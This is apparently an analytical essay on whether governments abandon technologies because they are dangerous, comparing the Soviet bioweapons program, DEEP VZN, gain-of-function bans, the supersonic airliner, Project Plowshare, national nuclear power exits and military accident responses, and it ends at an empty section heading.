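According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971. Four months later it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which made the program illegal when it took effect in 1975. The program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, not counting a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories were ready to make thousands of tons of biological weapons if a major war seemed near.

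The Soviet program was at least as dangerous as the American one. Soviet scientists had turned plague, which can spread from person to person, into a weapon. In 1937 the deputy director of a military institute unknowingly infected himself with plague, traveled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died, and the government then moved the institute to an island about 350 kilometers away (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the program continued for more than a decade.

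Soviet officials differed from American ones mainly in how useful they expected germ weapons to be. But in the late 1960s, a faction in the Soviet Defense Ministry argued that the program had achieved little and was unnecessary now that the country's nuclear forces were growing. Similar reasoning prevailed in Washington. Zilinskas credits two men with defeating the faction. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, argued that genetic engineering would produce much better weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the program, probably told his colleagues that the Americans had only moved their work into universities and private companies.

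Geography may also have mattered. The Soviet Union had fought border clashes with China in 1969, and nuclear weapons might have been a clumsy defense if Chinese troops had crossed the 4,300-kilometer frontier at many points. Leitenberg notes that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, so the likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe.

Ovchinnikov also wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed a crank theory of heredity and suppressed genetics. Former weapons scientists attribute to him the remark that the party would not pay for ten medicines but would pay for one weapon. As with American contractors and congressional districts, the program benefited its promoters whether or not the country needed it.

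American agents had also fed Moscow false reports of a secret germ program, some of them after Nixon's announcement. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, says these reports may have strengthened an existing Soviet suspicion. Leitenberg later told Congress he thought they had not affected the decision.

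The evidence on Soviet motives is thin. The key documents are still secret, and most of the witnesses were scientists who did not attend the meetings where officials decided. The two countries also differed politically, since Soviet leaders faced no hostile legislature or public protest. Even so, danger does not easily explain the contrast, because the hazard was similar or greater on the Soviet side. The contrast fits Scharre and Lamberth's view that military value matters most, though people with a stake in a weapon can persuade a government that it has value.

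### DEEP VZN

A small civilian program is better evidence that danger can be decisive. In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million project to look for unknown viruses in wild animals. It planned to train workers in 12 countries to collect samples safely and identify the viruses most likely to infect people. DT Next's *US shuts controversial $125 mn wildlife virus hunting programme over safety* lists its targets as coronaviruses and the families that include Ebola and Nipah. USAID hoped that finding such viruses early would help the world prepare for pandemics.

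Critics saw two ways the project could cause a pandemic instead of preventing one. A worker could catch a virus from an animal in a remote cave, or from a laboratory sample, and carry it to a city. Or the project could identify a virus that would spread well among people, and anyone with its genome and enough skill might then make it. White House officials worried that foreign governments would use the data for weapons, according to *Could our nation’s newest virus-hunting program cause the next pandemic?*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. Better gloves and masks would reduce the risk of infection but would not prevent misuse of the data.

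Two months after DEEP VZN's launch, White House officials Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend privately advised USAID's administrator, Samantha Power, to shut the project down, according to an account BMJ Group published in September 2023. BMJ Group also reported that USAID had quietly told Senate staff in July that it was ending the project. The agency said the decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming."

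Biosecurity specialists, including some inside the administration that had started the virus-hunting project, objected to its risks. Senator James Risch, a Republican, blocked its funding for the same reason. In his statement, *Risch on Termination of Virus Hunting Program*, he warned of "catastrophic outbreaks" and said that the risks far outweighed the benefits. Cost and technical failure do not explain the closure, because the project was cheap by federal standards and had not run long enough to fail.

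But the benefits were also in dispute. The biologist Richard Ebright told U.S. Right to Know that virus hunting had no practical civilian use. An earlier USAID program, PREDICT, had spent about $200 million over a decade and found roughly a thousand new viruses, but it gave no warning of COVID-19. In its statement, USAID mentioned impact as well as risk and ruled out further efforts to find unknown viruses before they reach people. Risch added that the work was outside the agency's purview.

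DEEP VZN was also easy to stop. Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reports that it had received about 10% of its money and had no approval to begin fieldwork. On those figures, the government had committed around $12.5 million. Few people's jobs depended on the remaining money, and none of the forces that protect failing programs had yet developed.

If DEEP VZN had been perfectly safe, it would probably have continued past 2023. White House officials would have had no reason to oppose it, and agencies often fund research of uncertain value. Danger was therefore very likely a deciding reason. It is less clear whether danger would have been enough to end a more valuable project. PREDICT had posed much the same risks for ten years without comparable opposition from the White House. The method had changed little by 2021, but a pandemic had killed millions of people,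 and nobody could rule out that a research accident had started it.

### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

American policy on gain-of-function research has changed direction several times. In this research, scientists alter a microbe to learn what makes it more infectious or more deadly. Controversy over this work grew in 2011, when two laboratories reported making a strain of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets.

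In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted 10 of them. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause and began sending such proposals to a special review panel. Officials had always presented the pause as temporary, so it was not abandonment, but it shows that they were willing to resume dangerous work under closer supervision when they considered it valuable.

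President Trump imposed stricter limits in an executive order of May 2025. He directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern," and to suspend it in the United States until a permanent policy was ready (Reason, 2025). NIH began to restrict applications two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House was supposed to finish the policy within 120 days but took more than a year.

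The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research, released on July 28, 2026, bans federal funding for the most dangerous work. The definition, quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), covers research that enhances a biological agent "in ways that make it more dangerous." Earlier rules applied to a limited list of microbes. Officials must now consider the possible consequences of an experiment with any microbe, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). Work that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH wrote its own detailed rules, according to the agency's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

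Danger is the only reason the government has emphasized for ending federal support for gain-of-function research, and no other explanation fits well. The experiments cost little and often succeed, and many scientists consider them useful. Infection Control Today (2026) summarizes their argument that the work shows how microbes evolve, guides vaccine design and helps researchers prepare for new diseases. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

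The administration does not share this view of the benefits. When Trump signed the order in 2025, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said such research does not protect people against pandemics. The government has ended its own support for the experiments but has not made them a crime, and it still pays for most other research on dangerous microbes. How much work stops will depend on what officials classify as dangerous.

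Policy can reverse without much new evidence when estimates of a small risk differ widely. Suppose a line of experiments has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, so the work would have to save at least that many lives a year to be worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, it needs to save only one life a year. Nobody can measure such small probabilities directly, and reasonable people may differ by a factor of a thousand. An administration that accepts the higher figure will stop research its predecessor approved, even if both care equally about the harm.

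Danger was almost certainly the deciding reason for the 2026 ban, since the government did not want to end research on microbes that posed no such risk. Of the programs considered here, this one has the best claim to have been both affordable and useful, at least in the opinion of many people who understood it, though the people who ended it disagreed.

### The supersonic airliner

Congress voted to end the American supersonic airliner program in March 1971. President Kennedy had begun the program in 1963 to compete with Concorde, which Britain and France were developing together. Boeing won the contract to build the plane, and the federal government agreed to pay most of the development cost. By the time the program ended, the government had spent close to $1 billion and Boeing had not finished a prototype.

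Noise was the main public complaint. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people beneath its whole route hear as a bang. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by subjecting Oklahoma City to 1,253 sonic booms over about six months. Roughly a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. By 1970 aviation regulators were proposing to ban civilian supersonic flights over land.

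Fear of damage to the ozone layer came late in the debate. In March 1971 the physicist James McDonald told a House subcommittee that water vapor from a fleet of supersonic airliners could thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of additional skin cancers. Supporters of the airliner mocked him because he also studied unidentified flying objects. In August, five months after the votes, the chemist Harold Johnston published a stronger argument based on nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. Concern about ozone may have swayed a few members of Congress, but it can't have caused the years of opposition before that.

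The economic case was weak even without these fears. The aircraft would have burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet. Boeing had to abandon its original design, with wings that swung back in flight, because it was too heavy. Private investors would not pay for development, and economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson opposed the subsidy.

The airliner's noise affected its economics, because a plane that could not fly supersonically over land could save time only on ocean routes. The ban that regulators proposed would have driven away many of the manufacturer's likely customers. The hazard therefore threatened the sponsor with lost sales rather than the expense of safety equipment.

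The House rejected further funding by 217 to 203 and the Senate by 51 to 46. If eight representatives or three senators had changed sides, the program would have survived for at least another year. Because the margins were so small, the aircraft's noise, its cost and the recession of 1970 may each have been decisive. A quiet aircraft with a larger market would probably have won those votes.

The American supersonic transport might have failed later even if Congress had kept funding it. Britain and France accepted much the same noise and finished Concorde, which entered service in 1976. Only their two national airlines flew it regularly, with 14 aircraft between them, and taxpayers never recovered the cost of development. The oil shock of 1973 had made its heavy fuel use even more expensive. Congress seems to have been right about the economics, but Concorde's long career suggests that governments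 would tolerate the hazard if they wanted the aircraft enough.

### Nuclear explosions for construction

Project Plowshare was the Atomic Energy Commission's attempt to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. It began in 1957 and included 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. Its engineers hoped to dig harbors and canals and to release natural gas from dense rock.

Nuclear explosives looked cheap for moving large amounts of earth. In 1964 the Commission priced a 10-kiloton explosive at $350,000 and a two-megaton one, with 200 times the energy, at $600,000. In the 1962 Sedan test in Nevada, a single device moved about 12 million tons of earth in moments. It also sent a cloud of radioactive dust across several states.

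Fallout was a major obstacle to the excavation plans. In 1962 the Commission shelved a plan to blast a harbor in northwestern Alaska after Inupiat villagers and several biologists objected, but it had also failed to find anyone who needed a harbor there. The 1963 test ban treaty then prohibited any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. This seriously hindered the most ambitious plan, a new canal across Central America, which would also have required moving tens of thousands of people. In 1970 a presidential commission concluded that nobody had yet shown nuclear excavation to be feasible, and it recommended digging any canal by conventional means.

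Radiation was less important to the failure of the gas projects. Between 1967 and 1973 the Commission and its industrial partners set off explosions in three gas fields in New Mexico and Colorado. The gas was slightly radioactive, and no utility wanted to sell it, but the wells also produced less than engineers had hoped. By 1974 the partners had invested about $82 million, and by one estimate 25 years of production would have returned only 15% to 40% of that. The projects would therefore have lost money even if the gas had been clean. Later wells might have recovered more of their cost, because some of the money had gone into research that would not have needed repeating.

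In 1974 Colorado voters amended the state constitution to require a public vote before any further nuclear explosion in the state. Federal money for Plowshare ran out a few years later. The program ended because it had no customers, and danger was one reason it had none. No president announced that the program was too dangerous.

The Soviet Union set off about 120 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988, for purposes including mapping rock layers, creating underground storage and putting out burning gas wells. Soviet planners did not have to find a private buyer or, as American planners did in Colorado, win a public vote. They could also count a job as useful without showing that it was profitable.

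### Whether any of them was useful and affordable

The table applies the two counterfactual questions to the American programs. Most of the answers are judgments about probability.

| Program | Would a safe version have ended? | Would a cheap and useful version have ended? | How its sponsor saw it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Probably, if nuclear weapons still made it redundant | Probably not | Affordable but of little use |
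| DEEP VZN | Probably not | Unclear | Affordable, with too little benefit for the risk |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | No | Unclear, though officials resumed it in 2017 | Affordable but of little use, against the view of many scientists |
| Supersonic airliner | Probably not in 1971, but perhaps later | Probably not | Useful to the president, too expensive for Congress |
| Plowshare | Probably for gas, less clearly for canals | Probably not | Promising at first, but without customers |

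None of these programs seemed clearly both useful and affordable to the officials who ended it. Each also had a substitute or could stop without much disruption. The military had nuclear weapons, airlines had jumbo jets, and engineers had ordinary explosives. Virologists could study known viruses or use less dangerous methods.

Relying on those officials is somewhat circular, however, because anyone who has decided that a program is too dangerous has a reason to play down its benefits, and anyone who wants to keep it has a reason to exaggerate them. What the sponsor thought before the argument about danger began is better evidence. By that test, DEEP VZN is a modest exception. When USAID launched the project in October 2021, it called it "a critical next step" against disease and was ready to pay the full $125 million. USAID received its first known warning from the White House that December,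 and then abandoned the project before fieldwork had provided any evidence of whether the searches would succeed.

This case refutes the claim that governments never abandon something they consider worthwhile because it is dangerous. But USAID had promised the project only about as much money as the Pentagon can spend on a single fighter jet, and no rival state gained any obvious advantage when the project ended.

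## The same danger where a technology was needed and where it was not

USAID could end a $125 million virus hunt without depriving anyone of something they relied on. Nuclear power is a harder test, because countries that depended on it to very different degrees faced the same accidents. On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded and burned at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the fallout reached much of Europe. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima in Japan, and three of them melted down.

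The danger of nuclear power varied by country, but these differences do not explain which countries gave it up. Chernobyl's reactor had design flaws that Western reactors did not share, and few European plants could be hit by a tsunami. But France and Germany mostly used the same type of reactor, yet France kept nuclear power while Germany gave it up. Japan also kept it, despite having far more earthquakes than either.

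### Who left and who stayed

The shares in the table are approximate.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity | Main substitutes | Party politics | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 5% in 1986 | Imported oil and gas, French electricity | Socialists in the governing coalition turned against nuclear power | Closed its last plants in 1990 |
| Germany | 22% in 2010 | Coal, Russian gas, wind and solar power | Social Democrats and Greens opposed it; the governing parties switched sides in 2011 | Closed its last reactors in 2023 |
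| France | 70% in 1986, over 75% in 2010 | Few at home | Most large parties supported it | Stayed |
| Britain | Under 20% both times | Coal, North Sea gas | Conservatives supported it after Chernobyl, and Labour did too by 2011 | Stayed |
| Japan | Over 25% in 2010 | Imported gas, coal and oil | The government planned an exit in 2012 but lost that year's election | Shut every reactor, then restarted some |

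Dependence on nuclear power explains the two extremes. Italy could replace its few reactors easily, especially since the price of oil had fallen by about half in 1986. In November 1987 Italians voted by large majorities to repeal three laws that helped the nuclear industry. The repeals did not require any plant to close, but the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power. France could not have closed its reactors without losing most of its electricity.

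Yet Italy had about as little fuel of its own as France. The main difference was that France had responded to the 1973 oil shock by building dozens of reactors and Italy had not. By 1986 nuclear power was much more useful to France, largely because of those reactors.

Dependence explains much less about the other three countries. Britain got a slightly smaller share of its electricity from reactors than Germany did and had plenty of coal and gas, but it stayed with nuclear power, partly because Margaret Thatcher's government had just defeated a year-long miners' strike. The government saw nuclear power as a way to rely less on coal miners, according to Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. It approved a new reactor, Sizewell B, 11 months after Chernobyl. In 1989 it dropped plans for three more because preparations to privatize the industry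 had shown how expensive nuclear electricity was.

Germany's voting system gave opponents of nuclear power more influence. The Greens had sat in the national parliament since 1983, and a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out the reactors by about 2022. In late 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's center-right coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Within days of the Fukushima disaster, she suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors offline. Her party still lost the state of Baden-Württemberg to the Greens two weeks after the disaster. That summer, parliament voted by a large majority to close eight of the 17 reactors for good and the rest by the end of 2022.

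The accident happened in Japan, whose grid had no connection to any other country's. By May 2012 all its reactors were offline, although two ran again for about a year. That September the government announced a plan to end nuclear power by the 2030s, but in December it lost an election to the Liberal Democratic Party, which dropped the plan. Replacing the lost electricity with imported fuel cost roughly 3.6 trillion yen in 2013. The government let reactors restart once they met stricter safety rules, but owners scrapped 21 of the country's 54, some because the upgrades would have cost too much.

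### Testing the explanations across countries

Five countries are too few to separate need from politics, so some researchers have compared more countries. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of earlier statistical studies. In one of these, Fuhrmann concluded that more economically developed countries were more likely to build reactors.

Makarin and colleagues examined all 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear power plant. After allowing for each country's own trend, they found that annual growth in the number of operating reactors fell after Chernobyl, by about 1.0 reactor in the average democracy and 0.3 elsewhere. A related working paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the slowdown in democracies was larger where fossil fuel reserves were large. We would expect this if substitutes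 make it easier to act on fear.

The researchers' explanation is that the coal, oil and gas industries took advantage of the accident. In the United States, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel firms cast fewer pro-nuclear votes after Chernobyl, but not before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. They were no more likely than others to speak about other threats to public safety, so their reason was probably not a general concern for safety. If this explanation is right, the accident affected nuclear power partly by giving an argument to people who already wanted to stop it for other reasons.

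The size of the effect is doubtful, however. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors years before Chernobyl, so growth in the country with the most reactors was bound to slow anyway once they finished their earlier orders. France, too, had built most of the reactors it needed. Democracies also had more growth to lose, since they had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. The same problem affects the study's estimate that the slowdown has caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, a figure that Makarin and colleagues themselves say should not be taken literally.

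They also found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that such reactors have more accidents. After Chernobyl, many countries gave up reactors they had not yet built and kept the ones they relied on, even though the new ones would probably have been safer.

### What Germany's exit cost

Germany closed working reactors that it had already paid to build. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly data on power plants to estimate what would have happened if Germany had kept running the reactors it closed after Fukushima. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The paper put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 draft put the cost higher, at about $12 billion. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal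 Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), attributed more than 70% of that to 1,100 extra deaths a year.

Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a disaster in Germany would cost €500 billion. Closing the reactors would then be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year only if it removed a yearly risk of 0.6% to 1.6%. By 2011 the world's reactors had operated for a combined 14,500 years or so and had suffered two disasters on this scale. At that rate, the ten or so reactors in the study would have had a combined risk of about 0.14% a year. Germany therefore acted as if it weighted the expected harm by a factor of four to 12, or as if it expected an accident to cost far more than €500 billion.

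But the cost was small for Germany, at roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of its economy. Much of it was also easy to overlook, because nobody can identify which people air pollution has killed. Voters who had never heard of those deaths did not knowingly accept them to be safer from reactors.

### Whether fear ended a useful technology

AI Impacts counts Italy and Germany among the countries that resisted a valuable technology, and estimates that such countries gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. These two cases are the strongest evidence that fear can lead a state to abandon a technology that works.

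The German case is particularly strong because the government had valued the reactors highly only months earlier. When it extended their lives in 2010, it expected to collect about €2.3 billion a year from a new tax on nuclear fuel. The reactors had not become less efficient or more expensive by the following March. An official review in May 2011 found German plants better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures. Merkel said she changed course because the accident had shown that even a country as technically advanced as Japan could not fully control the risks. If reactors had posed no danger, Germany would almost certainly have kept them.

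One objection is that Fukushima only restored a nuclear phase-out that Germany had already chosen. The last reactors closed at about the time the 2002 law had intended, and a later government of Social Democrats and Greens might have reversed Merkel's extension without any accident. So the disaster may have been a trigger. But this doesn't make danger less important, because fear of accidents and nuclear waste was also the main reason for the 2002 law.

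Another possible explanation is that Merkel cared more about losing the election in Baden-Württemberg than about meltdowns. If so, the voters' fear decided the matter rather than her own, as the French Greens' fears may have closed Superphénix. Whether the fear is the leader's or the voters' makes little difference when predicting what a democracy will do.

The more serious objection is that neither country badly needed its reactors. Merkel's ethics commission recommended that Germany leave nuclear power within a decade, which it thought possible because less risky alternatives existed. Germany could burn more coal, trade electricity with its neighbors and build more wind turbines. Italy lost even less. Danger was very probably a deciding reason in both countries, and in Germany it outweighed a benefit worth billions of euros a year. But neither case shows that fear could make a state abandon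 a technology for which it had no good substitute.

### When energy becomes scarce

If need matters this much, some states should return to nuclear power when energy runs short. Armenia did so even though its earthquake risk had not changed. The Soviet government closed the republic's only nuclear plant in 1989, after an earthquake elsewhere in Armenia had killed about 25,000 people. Armenia then became independent, fought a war with Azerbaijan and lost most of its fuel supplies to a blockade. Many households had electricity for only an hour or two a day. In 1995 the government restarted one of the two reactors.

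Ukraine made a similar choice after the Chernobyl disaster. Its parliament banned new reactors in 1990 and lifted the ban in 1993, during a severe energy shortage. Chernobyl's last reactor ran until December 2000. Nuclear power later supplied more than half of Ukraine's electricity, according to a Kennan Institute blog, which also notes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by the memory of the disaster.

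Germany is the main exception. Russia cut off most of Germany's gas supply in 2022, while three German reactors were still producing about 6% of the country's electricity. The government brought coal plants back into service and rushed to build terminals for imported gas, but it kept the reactors running only until April 15, 2023, three and a half months past their shutdown deadline. The operators had not ordered new fuel and the reactors were overdue for a major safety review, but a government that wanted the electricity badly enough could have dealt with both problems within a year or two.

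Other countries have moved further back toward nuclear power, though most have so far changed laws and plans more than electricity supplies.

**Belgium** passed a law in 2003 to close all seven of its reactors, and five had shut by the end of 2025. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government arranged for the other two to run for ten more years. Parliament repealed the 2003 law in May 2025. The state is now negotiating to buy the whole fleet from the French company Engie. World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports that the two sides still disagree about the price and have given themselves until December 12 to reach a deal. Two of the closed reactors will probably never run again, because engineers damaged their pressure vessels by taking samples to classify the waste, according to The Brussels Times' *Reactors in Doel and Tihange unlikely to be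 restarted after vessel sampling* (2026).

**Taiwan** closed its last reactor in May 2025. The governing Democratic Progressive Party had opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986. Global Taiwan Institute's *From “Nuclear-Free Homeland” to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026) explains that this was partly a way to challenge the authoritarian Kuomintang, which had built the reactors, so fear of accidents was never the party's only motive. The same party is now considering a restart. Liu's *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (2026) reports that higher fuel prices had added more than NT$70 billion (about $2.2 billion) to the state power company's gas costs by the end of August 2026, and that business groups were urging the government to hurry. In September, the nuclear regulator finished reviewing a restart plan for the Maanshan plant. The plant could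 operate again as soon as 2028, although World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026) notes that it must first pass further inspections.

**Italy** has kept its exit the longest. After Fukushima, 94% of those who voted in a referendum rejected new reactors. But on September 23, 2026, the Senate gave final approval to a return to nuclear power by 81 votes to 51. The energy minister cited volatile energy markets, international tensions and climate goals, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). The law gives the government 12 months to write detailed rules, according to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). It does not authorize any plant, but companies hope to have a first small reactor running by 2035.

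**Switzerland** banned new reactors after a referendum in 2017 but let existing ones keep running. Parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the ban. Opponents collected more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation* gives its date as February 28, 2027. The campaign will probably center on winter electricity, about a fifth of which the country imports, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). The president of the Greens has called nuclear power overpriced and a source of dangerous waste.

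**Japan** has gone furthest in practice. By late 2026 it had restarted 15 reactors, including one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, which belongs to the company that ran Fukushima. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) reports that the government plans to replace two to five old reactors by the 2040s, partly because it expects AI data centers to use more electricity. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) connects the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart to a global oil crisis.

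Japan also seems to have become more flexible about safety deadlines. In 2020 two reactors at Sendai had to shut down because their owner had not finished mandatory defenses against terrorism. In August 2026 the regulator extended the deadlines for such defenses, which prevented another shutdown (Ziegler 2026, *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*). But it still enforces the rules. In September another company withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka after a scandal over falsified earthquake data.

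Scarce energy has thus weakened all five of these exits or bans, but reactor designs have also improved, memories of both accidents have faded, and many people now worry more about climate change. The exits still had substantial effects while they lasted. Italy has gone 36 years without nuclear power, and an owner cannot easily restart a reactor after years of dismantling.

### Submarines after Thresher

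Nuclear power plants have substitutes, even if these are expensive or dirty, but some weapons had none that their owners trusted. On April 10, 1963, the USS Thresher, the US Navy's most advanced attack submarine, sank during a deep-diving test off New England, killing all 129 men aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room, and that the reactor had then shut down. Ice in the compressed-air lines seems to have kept the crew from emptying the ballast tanks to rise.

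The Navy limited how deep its submarines could dive, and that December it created a safety program called SUBSAFE. The program covers the parts that keep water out and bring a submarine back to the surface. Builders must document the material, workmanship and testing of each part before the Navy certifies the submarine to dive to its full depth. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It has since lost one, the Scorpion, whose SUBSAFE work was unfinished when it sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard.

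SUBSAFE made submarines take longer and cost more to build, just as new safety rules did for American reactors. But the Navy still finished the submarines of Thresher's class that were under construction, and by 1967 it also had 41 submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The Navy valued these enough to pay for the repairs because the Soviet Union could not reliably find them at sea, which made them the part of the American nuclear force most likely to survive a surprise attack.

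The Soviet Union and Russia had a worse record, losing at least four nuclear submarines in accidents at sea between 1970 and 2000, but Russia too still builds them.

### Hydrogen bombs after Palomares and Thule

From 1961 the US Air Force kept as many as a dozen B-52 bombers in the air at all times, armed with hydrogen bombs, so that an attack on its bases could not destroy all its bombers. On January 17, 1966, one of the B-52s collided with a tanker aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares, and seven airmen died. None of the bomber's four bombs caused a nuclear explosion, but the ordinary explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the area. The Navy took almost three months to recover another from the sea. American troops shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants to South Carolina.

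Spain banned flights with nuclear weapons over its territory. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed ending the airborne alert, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and the Air Force continued it with about four bombers in the air. On January 21, 1968, one of them caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. One crew member died, and the ordinary explosives in the plane's four bombs again spread plutonium. The crash also embarrassed Denmark, which governed Greenland and did not officially allow nuclear weapons there. The Pentagon stopped carrying nuclear weapons on alert flights the next day.

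The flights had already lost much of their purpose, so the speed of that decision is weak evidence that danger was decisive. By 1968 the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles on land and 656 on submarines. McNamara had wanted to end the flights two years earlier, partly because they were expensive. The crash at Thule probably made them end sooner than they otherwise would have.

An earlier accident involved the same type of aircraft and bomb as the crash at Thule. In January 1961 a B-52 on an airborne alert flight broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through several of the steps needed to set it off. This alarmed officials at least as much as Thule did. But the United States then had only a few dozen long-range missiles, and the Air Force expanded the airborne alert that year.

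The Air Force kept its hydrogen bombs after 1968 and had bombers loaded with them ready on the ground until 1991. The government gave up the most dangerous way of using the bombs once missiles could do the same job, and weapons designers began using explosives that were much less likely to go off in a crash.

These military cases show that a program can survive terrible accidents, and that a state can often repair a technology or use it less dangerously instead of abandoning it. They can't show how often this happens. Submarines and hydrogen bombs were also among the weapons their owners valued most, and there is no comparison case of an equally dangerous submarine fleet that the Navy hardly needed. The nuclear power comparison includes more countries, but they are not independent tests, because they all reacted to the same two disasters and watched what their neighbors did.

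The accidents could also have been much more destructive. If the bomb in North Carolina had exploded, the government might have grounded its armed bombers in 1961, no matter how few missiles it had.

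## Collections of cases in which states held back

Some researchers have gathered cases of restraint, including many in which nobody ever built the technology. These collections are a good place to look for a useful technology that states rejected only because it was dangerous. They are much worse for estimating how often this happens, because the people who compiled them were looking for restraint.

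### A survey of about 160 candidates

Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI policy, compiled an unusually long list. In an online comment, he put it at about 160 candidate cases, rated them subjectively by how strong the restraint was, and said that many needed much more analysis. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, gives a sample that includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, French hovertrains, radiological weapons, and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

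Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. They remember new weapons and broken treaties more easily than weapons that nobody built, and some decisions to hold back left no public record. People may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even though officials gave it up because of its risks.

States have probably held back in many cases that are now forgotten, but those cases may reveal little about the role of danger. A valuable technology tends to keep its advocates, who propose it again when circumstances change. The forgotten technologies were therefore probably less useful, on average, than the ones people remember.

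Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to separate. In some of his cases, officials seem to have thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In others, they were caught up in bureaucratic infighting or diplomatic bargaining. He sees genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases." He still concludes that states have held back more often than one would expect from their rational interests.

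Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, asked whether many of the entries had ordinary technical, economic or military explanations. He picked out Maas's claim that electric cars lost to gasoline cars in the early 1900s because buyers saw gasoline cars as more masculine. He thought weak batteries were a far likelier reason, since the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader replied that culture affects what people count as useful, and that more demand for electric cars might have paid for better batteries sooner. That may be true, but nobody in this dispute thinks danger stopped the electric car.

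The objection also applies to some of the more dangerous entries. Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to concerns about risk as well as cost, although Kennedy ended the American program over its poor performance and high price. Another entry is Project West Ford, in which the United States put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit in 1963 to reflect radio signals. Astronomers objected, but communications satellites were also about to relay signals better.

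Maas also lists nuclear-powered cruise missiles. The United States stopped developing one in 1964, when ballistic missiles could already reach the same targets faster. Russia later found a new use for such a missile, evading American missile defenses, even though the radiation hazard remained. In October 2025 it announced that it had flown one for about 15 hours.

States can usually revive what they abandon, though sometimes slowly. In *Technically Lost*, a later essay on his criticalmaas newsletter, Maas looked for technologies that humanity had lost for good and found very few. He also found that skills can fade within little more than a decade. NASA kept the blueprints for the main engine of its Moon rocket, yet engineers had to redesign most of it in 2013 because the original builders had never written down much of what they knew.

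### Geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials

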